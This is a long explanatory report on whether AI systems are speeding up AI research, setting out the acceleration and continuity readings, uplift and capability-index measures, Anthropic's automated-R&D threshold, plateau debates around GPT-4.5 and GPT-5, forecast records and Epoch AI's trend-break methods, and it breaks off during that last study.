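# Is AI Already Speeding Up AI Research? Competing Readings of the 2024 to 2026 Record

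## The dispute and the quantities it turns on

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out multi-step tasks, write and run code, fix the software that training depends on, and conduct experiments. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this growing delegation of research work AI R&D automation. According to AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI systems in some projects also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

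Between 2024 and 2026, AI came to write most of the code at the leading AI companies. It is disputed whether this has made AI itself advance any faster. Better models can take on more of the research that produces the next models, which could create a feedback loop. If the loop is strong, each generation of models should improve more on the last or arrive sooner. The loop may also be weak, and AISI notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

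The full form of the loop is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, with little or no human work. The statistician I. J. Good described something like it in the 1960s. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, traces the phrase to blog posts of the 2000s about an AI that redesigns its own cognitive algorithms. AISI reserves the term for a process that needs no human intervention, and by that standard it had not begun as of November 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, uses the term more loosely. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* covers systems that can modify their own behaviour, which might include much current work. People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore only be using the term differently.

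### Two readings of one record

On the acceleration reading, AI progress has sped up and AI's own contribution to research is a main cause. Ajeya Cotra argues for this reading about as strongly as anyone has in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and she starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). She took no part in that study, and Anthropic largely redacted its most informative evidence. In her reading, capabilities at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI is probably most of the reason the faster pace has lasted.

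She argues that much of any speed-up among researchers doesn't carry through to the finished model, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and better methods are only one source of better models. If the models are nonetheless improving twice as fast, she infers that the researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, perhaps ten times, with wide uncertainty. Better models should then speed the researchers up further. Others moved toward similar views after METR published. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) picks out two prominent reactions: a new forecast from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and new predictions from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks very rapid progress is close.

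On the continuity reading, progress has kept its earlier pace, or any speed-up is due to something other than AI doing research. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects progress to be incredibly rapid compared with nearly any other technology. But he finds no sign of acceleration in the data. He argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too.

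In a September 2026 note, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes several things that people tend to conflate: delegating tasks to AI, automating them, automating a whole process, making progress faster, and recursive self-improvement. He argues that none of these implies the next. He cites software engineering as a precedent, because many companies have come close to having AI write all their code, yet they ship software only moderately faster and the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects that in research, too, people will hand AI whatever they can specify as a task and keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise and still essential, so they will remain the bottleneck. He also points to what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual researchers have grown more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. If everyone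 consults the same few models, their ideas may grow more alike and the paradox may get worse.

Lambert's view is closer to the middle. He thinks self-improvement is real and expects it to produce a year or more of rapid progress, but denies that it leads to runaway improvement.

Naam and Narayanan wrote in September 2026, before METR's assessment appeared, so neither was responding to it. Naam also argues mainly against a runaway, while Cotra mainly claims that the pace has doubled. Both could be right, because a loop too weak to sustain itself could still have doubled the pace once.

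### Four quantities

Much of the confusion comes from taking evidence about one quantity as evidence about another. Four of them need keeping apart.

The **share of code AI writes** is the quantity that makes headlines. Marcus Walsh's *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* (2026) gives a reported figure of 80% for Claude's codebase. A share shows who produced the output, but not how much there was, how useful it was or how long it took. Once a company nears 100%, the figure can hardly rise further, whatever happens to its research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish a broader figure, the share of all AI research and development that AI performs. This is closer to the question of whether AI is speeding up research, but it has the same limits because it is also a share.

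**Researcher uplift** is the factor by which AI tools multiply the useful work a researcher does in a given time. With an uplift of 2, a day's work takes half a day. Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She warns against picturing it as a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Uplift also differs from the volume of code produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies an uplift from coding agents of more than 2, which is a large gain but far less than 8.

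The **pace of algorithmic progress** is how quickly better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a given ability. Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from August 2025, defines the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up compute to match the newer model using only the older methods. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its methods halved the compute needed for a given result, effective compute grew fourfold.

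The fourth and last quantity is the **pace of capability progress**, meaning how fast the best models' measured abilities rise from all causes combined. These causes include bigger data centres, more staff, better data and better methods, whether found by people or AI. Although the dispute is about this quantity, most of the striking numbers are about the first.

AI can write most of a researcher's code while speeding up their overall work only modestly. In an invented example, a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending ten on writing code and thirty on deciding what to try, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI now writes 80% of the code, which cuts the ten hours to two, but checking the AI's code takes another two. The same work now takes 34 hours, an uplift of about 1.18.

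Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments, and that has not changed. Suppose, then, that only half of the gain carries over to algorithmic progress, which runs 9% faster. If training compute and algorithms each used to bring a threefold gain a year, effective compute used to grow ninefold a year and now grows a little under tenfold. Progress that used to take twelve months now takes eleven and a half. Even with AI writing 80% of the code, the change would be very hard to see on any chart of capabilities.

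If AI also took over most of the remaining thirty hours, the same 80% share of code could go with a very large uplift. Because the share is compatible with either reading, it does little to settle the dispute.

### Measuring capability

No single test can follow AI over several years, because new models soon reach the top score and the test stops telling them apart. Researchers therefore build a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) so that they can compare models of different dates. Three such indexes matter here:

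- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is public, and the research group Epoch AI keeps it.
- The AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which also covers models the company has not released.
- The General Capability Index (GCI) is Google DeepMind's internal index.

METR maintains a different kind of measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This unit is easier to grasp than index points, but the result depends on which tasks the testers choose.

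Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, and this change complicates every long trend. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Reasoning models learn in this stage to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024.

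Jared Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. Older research on effective compute often measured models by how well they predict text. METR dropped that measure for this reason and instead asked its forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. Any estimate of how much effective compute has grown since 2024 therefore depends on a judgment about how much reasoning training improved the models.

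### Why a straight line is already fast

METR's older estimate was that time horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon grows to about 3.3 hours after one year and nearly 11 after two. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where equal steps up the axis multiply the value by the same factor. Capability indexes behave roughly like such a chart, since steady gains in points have accompanied repeated multiplication of time horizons and compute. A straight line on an index therefore means that models are improving very quickly, and someone who thinks progress is merely on trend may still expect far more capable systems within a few years.

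In this debate, acceleration means an increase in the growth rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At the faster rate, a one-hour horizon reaches 100 hours in two years. The date at which the growth rate changes is called a trend break, and much of the statistical argument is over whether and when one occurred.

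A trend line can also steepen when no individual company has sped up. The writer Benjamin Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold early in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total grew faster as Anthropic came to make up more of it, though neither company's own growth rate changed. A chart of the world's best models could steepen for the same reason when a faster developer overtakes a slower one.

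### The claims inside each reading

Under the acceleration reading, capability progress sped up and AI caused all or a large part of the speedup. Capability trends can support the claim that progress sped up, but they cannot establish that AI was the cause, because that depends on how fast progress would have been without AI tools, which nobody can observe directly.

The continuity reading covers three different claims, and its holders do not all make the same one.

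The plainest claim is that there was no rise. Lambert's earlier essay *State of play of AI progress* says measured capabilities "aren't accelerating, they're continuing". This claim is the easiest to refute with new data, since a clear break in the trend would be enough.

Another claim is that the pace rose for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Companies bought far more computing power, hired more people, and began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which had started from a small base. *METR Time Horizons* accepts that growth was faster but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest. A trend break is consistent with this claim, but a fast pace that continued after these other causes faded would be evidence against it.

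The third claim is that AI helps a great deal, but only enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and each further one takes more work. Naam and Cotra agree about this difficulty but disagree about whether progress has sped up. Naam suggests that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. Cotra argues that if progress has sped up even though ideas are getting harder to find, AI's contribution must be larger than it looks.

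### Anthropic's threshold as a worked definition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, turns the acceleration reading into something one could in principle check. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, models cross the threshold for automated R&D in either of two ways. They could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which two conditions must hold:

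1. Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. The comparison is both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant AI contributions to the research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
2. It is plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to headcount, compute or general productivity, so that the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

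Doubling here means fitting two years of baseline progress into one. In Anthropic's illustration, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a baseline year, for a combined ninefold gain. The doubled rate is therefore about 81-fold (nine times nine) a year. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of baseline algorithmic progress in one.

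Anthropic's condition on pace is stricter than its condition on cause. It requires a doubling against the harder of two baselines, though an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, and it requires only that AI be a plausible cause. A doubling with a plausible but unproven AI cause would therefore qualify, while a 50% speed-up caused entirely by AI would not. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed this threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had crossed its early-warning threshold.

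A doubling is a high bar by the standards of earlier forecasts, though METR used a higher one, a tripling of the pace, in its 2025 pilot survey. METR asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

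Anthropic needed several attempts to word the threshold. In February 2026 it wrote of compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. This could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic (2026) specified the former, since doubling an input does not necessarily double the result. The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which progress is steady or even slowing but still dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the forces slowing progress might go on cancelling AI's help and the trend might simply continue. This is almost exactly the third continuity claim. Even in this case, a company that gave up its AI tools would see its progress slow sharply.

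## Plateau arguments and the reception of flagship models

In late 2024 it became popular to claim that AI progress was about to stall, which went further than anything in the continuity reading. For years developers had improved their models mainly by pretraining them with more computing power on more data, and several reports suggested that this had begun to produce smaller gains.

### The argument of late 2024

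In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an unreleased OpenAI model code-named Orion. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), which summarised the story, employees who tested Orion found that it beat OpenAI's existing models, but by less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. In some areas, such as coding, it might not be reliably better. OpenAI had set up a "foundations team" to find ways to keep improving its models as new training data ran short.

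Other companies seemed to have similar trouble. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relayed reports from unnamed insiders about Google and Anthropic. Google's next Gemini model was reportedly improving more slowly than expected despite more data and processing power. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was reportedly late, and its performance had so far not matched its size and cost. By 26 November, Sparks (2024) wrote in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* that the era of exponential AI growth might be ending.

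Ilya Sutskever gave the plateau argument much of its authority, because he had co-founded OpenAI and was one of the best-known champions of scaling. He told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In December he told NeurIPS, a large annual conference of AI researchers, that pretraining as they knew it would end. CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* records his reason, which was that computing power keeps growing as hardware, algorithms and clusters improve, while "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel and said that it had peaked.

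A power law underlies this. Researchers have found that each equal percentage cut in pretraining loss requires multiplying compute by the same factor. To take invented figures, if ten times the compute cuts the loss by 10%, a developer who starts at a loss of 3.0 reaches 2.7 with ten times the compute, 2.43 with a hundred times and about 2.19 with a thousand times. If the first run cost $1 million, the last costs $1 billion and lowers the loss by about 0.24 from the run before it, compared with 0.3 for the $10 million run.

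Larger training runs also need more text. By a common rule of thumb, making good use of a hundred times the compute requires about ten times the data. Companies could buy more chips, but they had already used much of the good text on the internet.

This doesn't make a stall inevitable. In the example, returns shrink even though the power law holds perfectly, and they shrank in the same sense from GPT-2 to GPT-4, when progress was rapid. A real change would be a run that performed worse than the law predicts, or a next step that nobody could afford or find the data for. Leaks about a disappointing model aren't enough to distinguish between these cases, or to rule out a training run that simply went badly.

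Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reports that Sutskever expected future systems to reason and act as agents, and thought the field might find new approaches beyond pretraining, so he was not predicting a stall either. In the same month, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) attacked the plateau story in *Scaling Laws* as the work of part-time prognosticators and of journalists with noisy evidence. They argued that developers needed scale more than ever, and discussed other ways to use it, such as synthetic data (training material that models produce) and extra compute while a model answers. The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to, since both expected much of the next progress to come from something other than plain pretraining on internet text.

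### GPT-4.5, Llama 4 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. It was the closest the public got to a clean test of the plateau argument, because OpenAI had trained it mainly by pretraining and hadn't made it a reasoning model. OpenAI's launch figures supported both sides. On a set of problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 solved about 37%, compared with 9% for the older GPT-4o and about 87% for o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model. More pretraining still made a better model, but on problems like these it was a poor use of money compared with teaching a model to reason. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to outside developers in July.

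When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high rank on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, but it had entered an unreleased version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower. Meta also held back the largest model in the family. The episode damaged Meta's reputation, but it is weak evidence about AI in general because other companies had better models at the time.

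GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025, with much higher expectations. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could follow instructions to some extent, and GPT-4 could pass a bar exam and help with real work. Many people expected another step of that size. Within days of the release, more than 4,000 users had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, found GPT-5 "just fine", slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. In his New Yorker article of the same name, he quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and observes that views like Marcus's had come to seem moderate.

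Some writers drew wider conclusions from GPT-5's release. Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, saw it as a setback for forecasters who extend straight lines on a graph, because the next point on the line "blew no one's mind". The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5 has AI just plateaued* extends the argument about diminishing returns to reasoning. It compares a reasoning model to someone planning a route, who may gain only 5% from considering another hundred alternatives and must decide how much more thinking is worthwhile. If that is right, reasoning models would also run into steeply rising costs.

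Some people were disappointed by GPT-5 without thinking it was a bad model. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025), an AI researcher said it was a disappointment only relative to expectations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, agreed that OpenAI had overhyped the release and that the jump was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he considered at least two and probably three of the GPT-5 models the best in their class, and he worried that a botched launch would give decision makers in Washington the false impression that progress had stopped.

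METR tested GPT-5 at the time and measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, according to the forum post *tdko's shortform*. The previous best, xAI's Grok 4, had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, and OpenAI's own o3 had one of 1 hour 32 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20. These gains were modest, but o3 was less than four months old. On METR's older estimate of seven-month doublings, an increase from o3's 50% horizon to GPT-5's should take almost exactly four months, so GPT-5 improved on o3 by about as much as the old trend implied. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for that summer even suggested that AI's ability to work autonomously might recently have been improving faster than the long-term trend.

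GPT-5's result did count against the most aggressive forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, includes a "superexponential" curve, on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. According to the poster tdko, the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's. tdko called the result strong evidence against the curve. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached only 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% success, which METR again described as on trend.

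However, METR's range for that model ran from 75 to 350 minutes. With so much uncertainty, one new model can't show whether a trend has sped up or slowed down, although it could have shown a collapse, and there was none.

### Why a model on trend can disappoint

A model's reception depends on how it compares with what people expected, and expectations can change a great deal while progress stays steady. At least three things widened the gap between GPT-5 and what people expected.

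Frequent releases hide cumulative progress. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 29 months before GPT-5, and doubling every seven months over that period makes the time horizon roughly 18 times longer. Someone who had used nothing in between would have seen the whole gain at once. People who followed AI closely had already seen most of it in o1, o3 and competing models, so GPT-5 added only the factor of 1.5 over o3. The columnist Ezra Klein makes this point in the Oman Observer's *How GPT-5 surprised me* (2025). He doesn't dispute that GPT-5 advanced the frontier only slightly, but he was impressed by it, and OpenAI had been releasing models at a relentless pace.

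The name GPT-5 also raised expectations too high. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a forum post by someone who had expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, describes GPT-5 as more of a product release than a new base model. It was a family of models with a router that chose one of them for each request. It was therefore hardly designed to be the next big test of pretraining, though some people read it that way, and GPT-4.5 had already provided that test.

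Most users rarely give a model work hard enough to show the difference. Among the tasks on which an early reviewer preferred GPT-4o were a YouTube thumbnail and an invitation to a birthday party. An older model can already do both, so the choice between it and a better one comes down to taste. Read's *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)* attributes some of the disappointment to the chatbot's voice and personality, and compares the mood to the short-lived complaints that follow a redesign of Facebook or Instagram. A programmer who hands over two hours of work at a time would notice a longer time horizon, but far fewer users worked that way.

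Many ordinary users first tried a reasoning model when GPT-5's router sent some of their requests to one, although such models had been available for nearly a year. These users should have seen an unusually large improvement on hard questions. Many were still bored or annoyed, which suggests that they weren't asking hard questions or that they cared more about the old model's tone.

### AI as normal technology

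Interest in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* rose sharply after the release of GPT-5. The Knight First Amendment Institute had published it in April 2025. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, a superintelligence that will transform society by itself. Many readers nevertheless took the essay to be an argument that AI progress was slowing.

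Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, tried to correct this a month after GPT-5 came out. They argue that once a capability exists, someone still has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to change, often through collective action that better models don't make easier. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

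Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that nobody should adopt their view because of a disappointing release, or drop it because of a breakthrough the next day. They found it strange that one product update could change people's minds about the whole course of AI. They also thought GPT-5 succeeded in one respect, because OpenAI had aimed at usability and the router greatly increased the use of reasoning models.

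On this account, the absence of large economic effects is weak evidence about whether models are improving faster. It is compatible with the pace of capability progress having doubled or not having changed at all. The account is relevant to the dispute because AI companies are also organisations with habits and bottlenecks, so Narayanan's doubts about handing over the work between tasks to AI apply to them too.

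Their treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed. In the 2025 guide they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, and that their framework would hold even if AI did improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems. By July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, was defending the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and he gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

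Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026), goes a little further. It announces a research organisation called STABL, one of whose four research questions is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect capabilities to continue improving quickly. They also think there is a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended work such as research, where it has advanced less. Some people cite "normal technology" as a plateau argument, which its authors don't believe.

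### The argument since GPT-5

Sutskever returned to the subject in a November 2025 interview, describing an age of scaling giving way to an age of research. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a forum post, objects that theorising of this sort can be "incredibly simplistic". If Sutskever is right, though, the usual conclusion of plateau arguments may not follow, because when new ideas limit progress more than computing power does, anything that produces ideas faster becomes more valuable, including AI that does research.

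*AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) still made the blunt version of the plateau argument in June 2026. Later results on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, count against that claim if it is applied to the capabilities of the best models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 52% on the first three tiers in April, and by September the best result on the benchmark was 94%.

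Ramez Naam makes a more careful argument and doesn't predict a stall. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from capability-index scores with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's use in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply.

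The first of these findings concerns the models' level of ability. Real projects are messier than test tasks, so a model can do far worse on them and still be improving just as fast. Only the second finding concerns the pace of improvement, and it covers four months at one company. Still, Naam's objection is harder to dismiss than the complaints about GPT-5, because he looks at the kind of work that would have to speed up for AI to accelerate AI research.

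### How the forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic.

His clearest example is FrontierMath. In August 2025, the month of GPT-5, Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more bullish than most of the panel. The best models had reached 40% by the end of 2025, and the 94% of September 2026 came more than three years ahead of his schedule. Other results went the same way:

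- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. Models reached 53% a year before that date.
- Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
- In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for AI solving an open mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

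Time-horizon figures suggest that progress has run months behind the *AI 2027* curve, which GPT-5 had seemed to refute. If the figures are comparable, the 80% horizon rose from 25 minutes in August 2025 to three hours in April 2026, doubling roughly every three months. The curve had put it at four hours at the end of 2025. Todd cites an estimate that the world has moved 70–90% as quickly as the scenario.

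*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the AI Forecast Ledger's tracker of prominent public predictions, gives a much less flattering record. By early September it had settled five predictions and marked four as missed. Three of the misses were promises by company leaders about 2025: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that agents would join the workforce. The ledger covers only the most prominent predictions, and five is a very small sample. Its results also fit Todd's better than they first appear to, because he found that what company leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. A ledger with fixed deadlines counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss.

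Predictions based on Orion or GPT-5 that AI was about to stop improving proved wrong within about a year. The narrower point about pretraining held up better. Developers turned to reasoning models as another source of improvement, and later gains didn't depend on ever-larger training runs in the way the old pattern suggested. For example, Jared Kaplan's figures for the compute used to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models are lower than outside estimates.

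The surprise is only partial evidence that AI progress sped up, since a forecast can also be too low because the forecaster misread a steady trend. Todd admits to doing this. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had expected the later steps to be much smaller. Benchmarks also cover a limited range of difficulty, so steadily improving models can score close to zero for years and then pass through most of the range in a few months. FrontierMath's impressive rise from 40% to 94% therefore doesn't by itself show that the underlying pace changed.

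Todd's other explanation is more relevant to the dispute. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between it and the older trend. The faster trend continued, and he thinks he also gave too little weight to further acceleration. This is evidence against the simplest continuity claim, that the pace never rose.

Models doing better than forecast is weak evidence that AI was the cause, because heavier spending on reinforcement learning could also have carried them past the forecasts. The forecasters were predicting scores, revenue and dates, so their errors would look the same whether people or AI had found the improvements.

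## What public capability measures show

The ECI and METR's time horizon cover a much wider range of difficulty than a single benchmark such as FrontierMath, so they are better evidence about the pace of progress. Both began to rise faster in 2024. Neither had clearly sped up again by November 2026, at least for publicly available models.

### How the two measures work

The ECI rests on item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, comes from educational testing and lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

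score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from one table of results, so scores on four benchmarks are enough to estimate a model's capability.

As an invented example, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Models with capabilities of 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 should score about 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Capability rises by ten points each time, but the gains in score shrink from 23 percentage points to 7. Someone who looked only at this benchmark would think progress was slowing. The index corrects for this by giving more weight to harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on easier ones.

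The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Each score is also an estimate. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scores 161.7, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9.

For the time horizon, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve:

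chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and an AI model that succeeds at a task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows the code. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

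When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon, but the relationship is loose. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 on the ECI, yet *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about five hours, more than twice GPT-5's.

### Testing for a trend break

The simplest test compares a straight line with a bent one:

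y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t₀)

The measure y rises by b a year before the date t₀ and by b + c a year afterwards. If c is zero, there is no break, and if c is 0.9 times b, progress is 90% faster after t₀.

A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because the analyst can choose the date and size of the bend. To compare the two fairly, the analyst can penalise the bent line for its extra parameters, or fit both lines to early data only and check how well each predicts the rest.

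In an early test of this kind, Epoch AI estimated that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon by 40% in October 2024. The gap between the dates probably means little, because few models set records around then. GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year, and Claude 3 Opus, which replaced it in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points higher.

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that claims about acceleration need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, and that AI has no such scale. Without one, stretching the upper part of a graph's vertical axis can turn a straight line into a bent one. Epoch AI intends a ten-point increase to be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI, but qualifies this with "in theory".

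If Lewis is right, analysts can establish that an index sped up, but not that AI capability did. The ECI and the time horizon both sped up in 2024, which is some evidence that capability did too, because they use different units and a quirk of one scale wouldn't affect the other. But both draw heavily on the same kind of task, which weakens this evidence.

### Epoch AI's acceleration study

The most thorough public test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It covers four measures:

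- the ECI, with data going back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index that combines several benchmarks, including FrontierMath
- an index of results on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write working code under tight constraints

The study fits eight curves to each measure. From the slowest implied growth to the fastest, they are:

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
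|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own starting level and their own constant pace |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | It changes once, if the data justify a bend |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | It rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
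| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | It keeps rising, in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | It grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at a fixed date |

The time horizon is already on a logarithmic scale, so even the first curve means exponential growth in hours.

Epoch AI judged the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. Then it added the next observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the data. The tests on the other three measures started from different dates between January 2024 and January 2025. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the typical size of the prediction error over the following six months.

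They also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-breaking models or only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To test each winning curve, they dropped observations and checked whether another curve then ranked first. They describe this check as approximate, not a formal statistical test.

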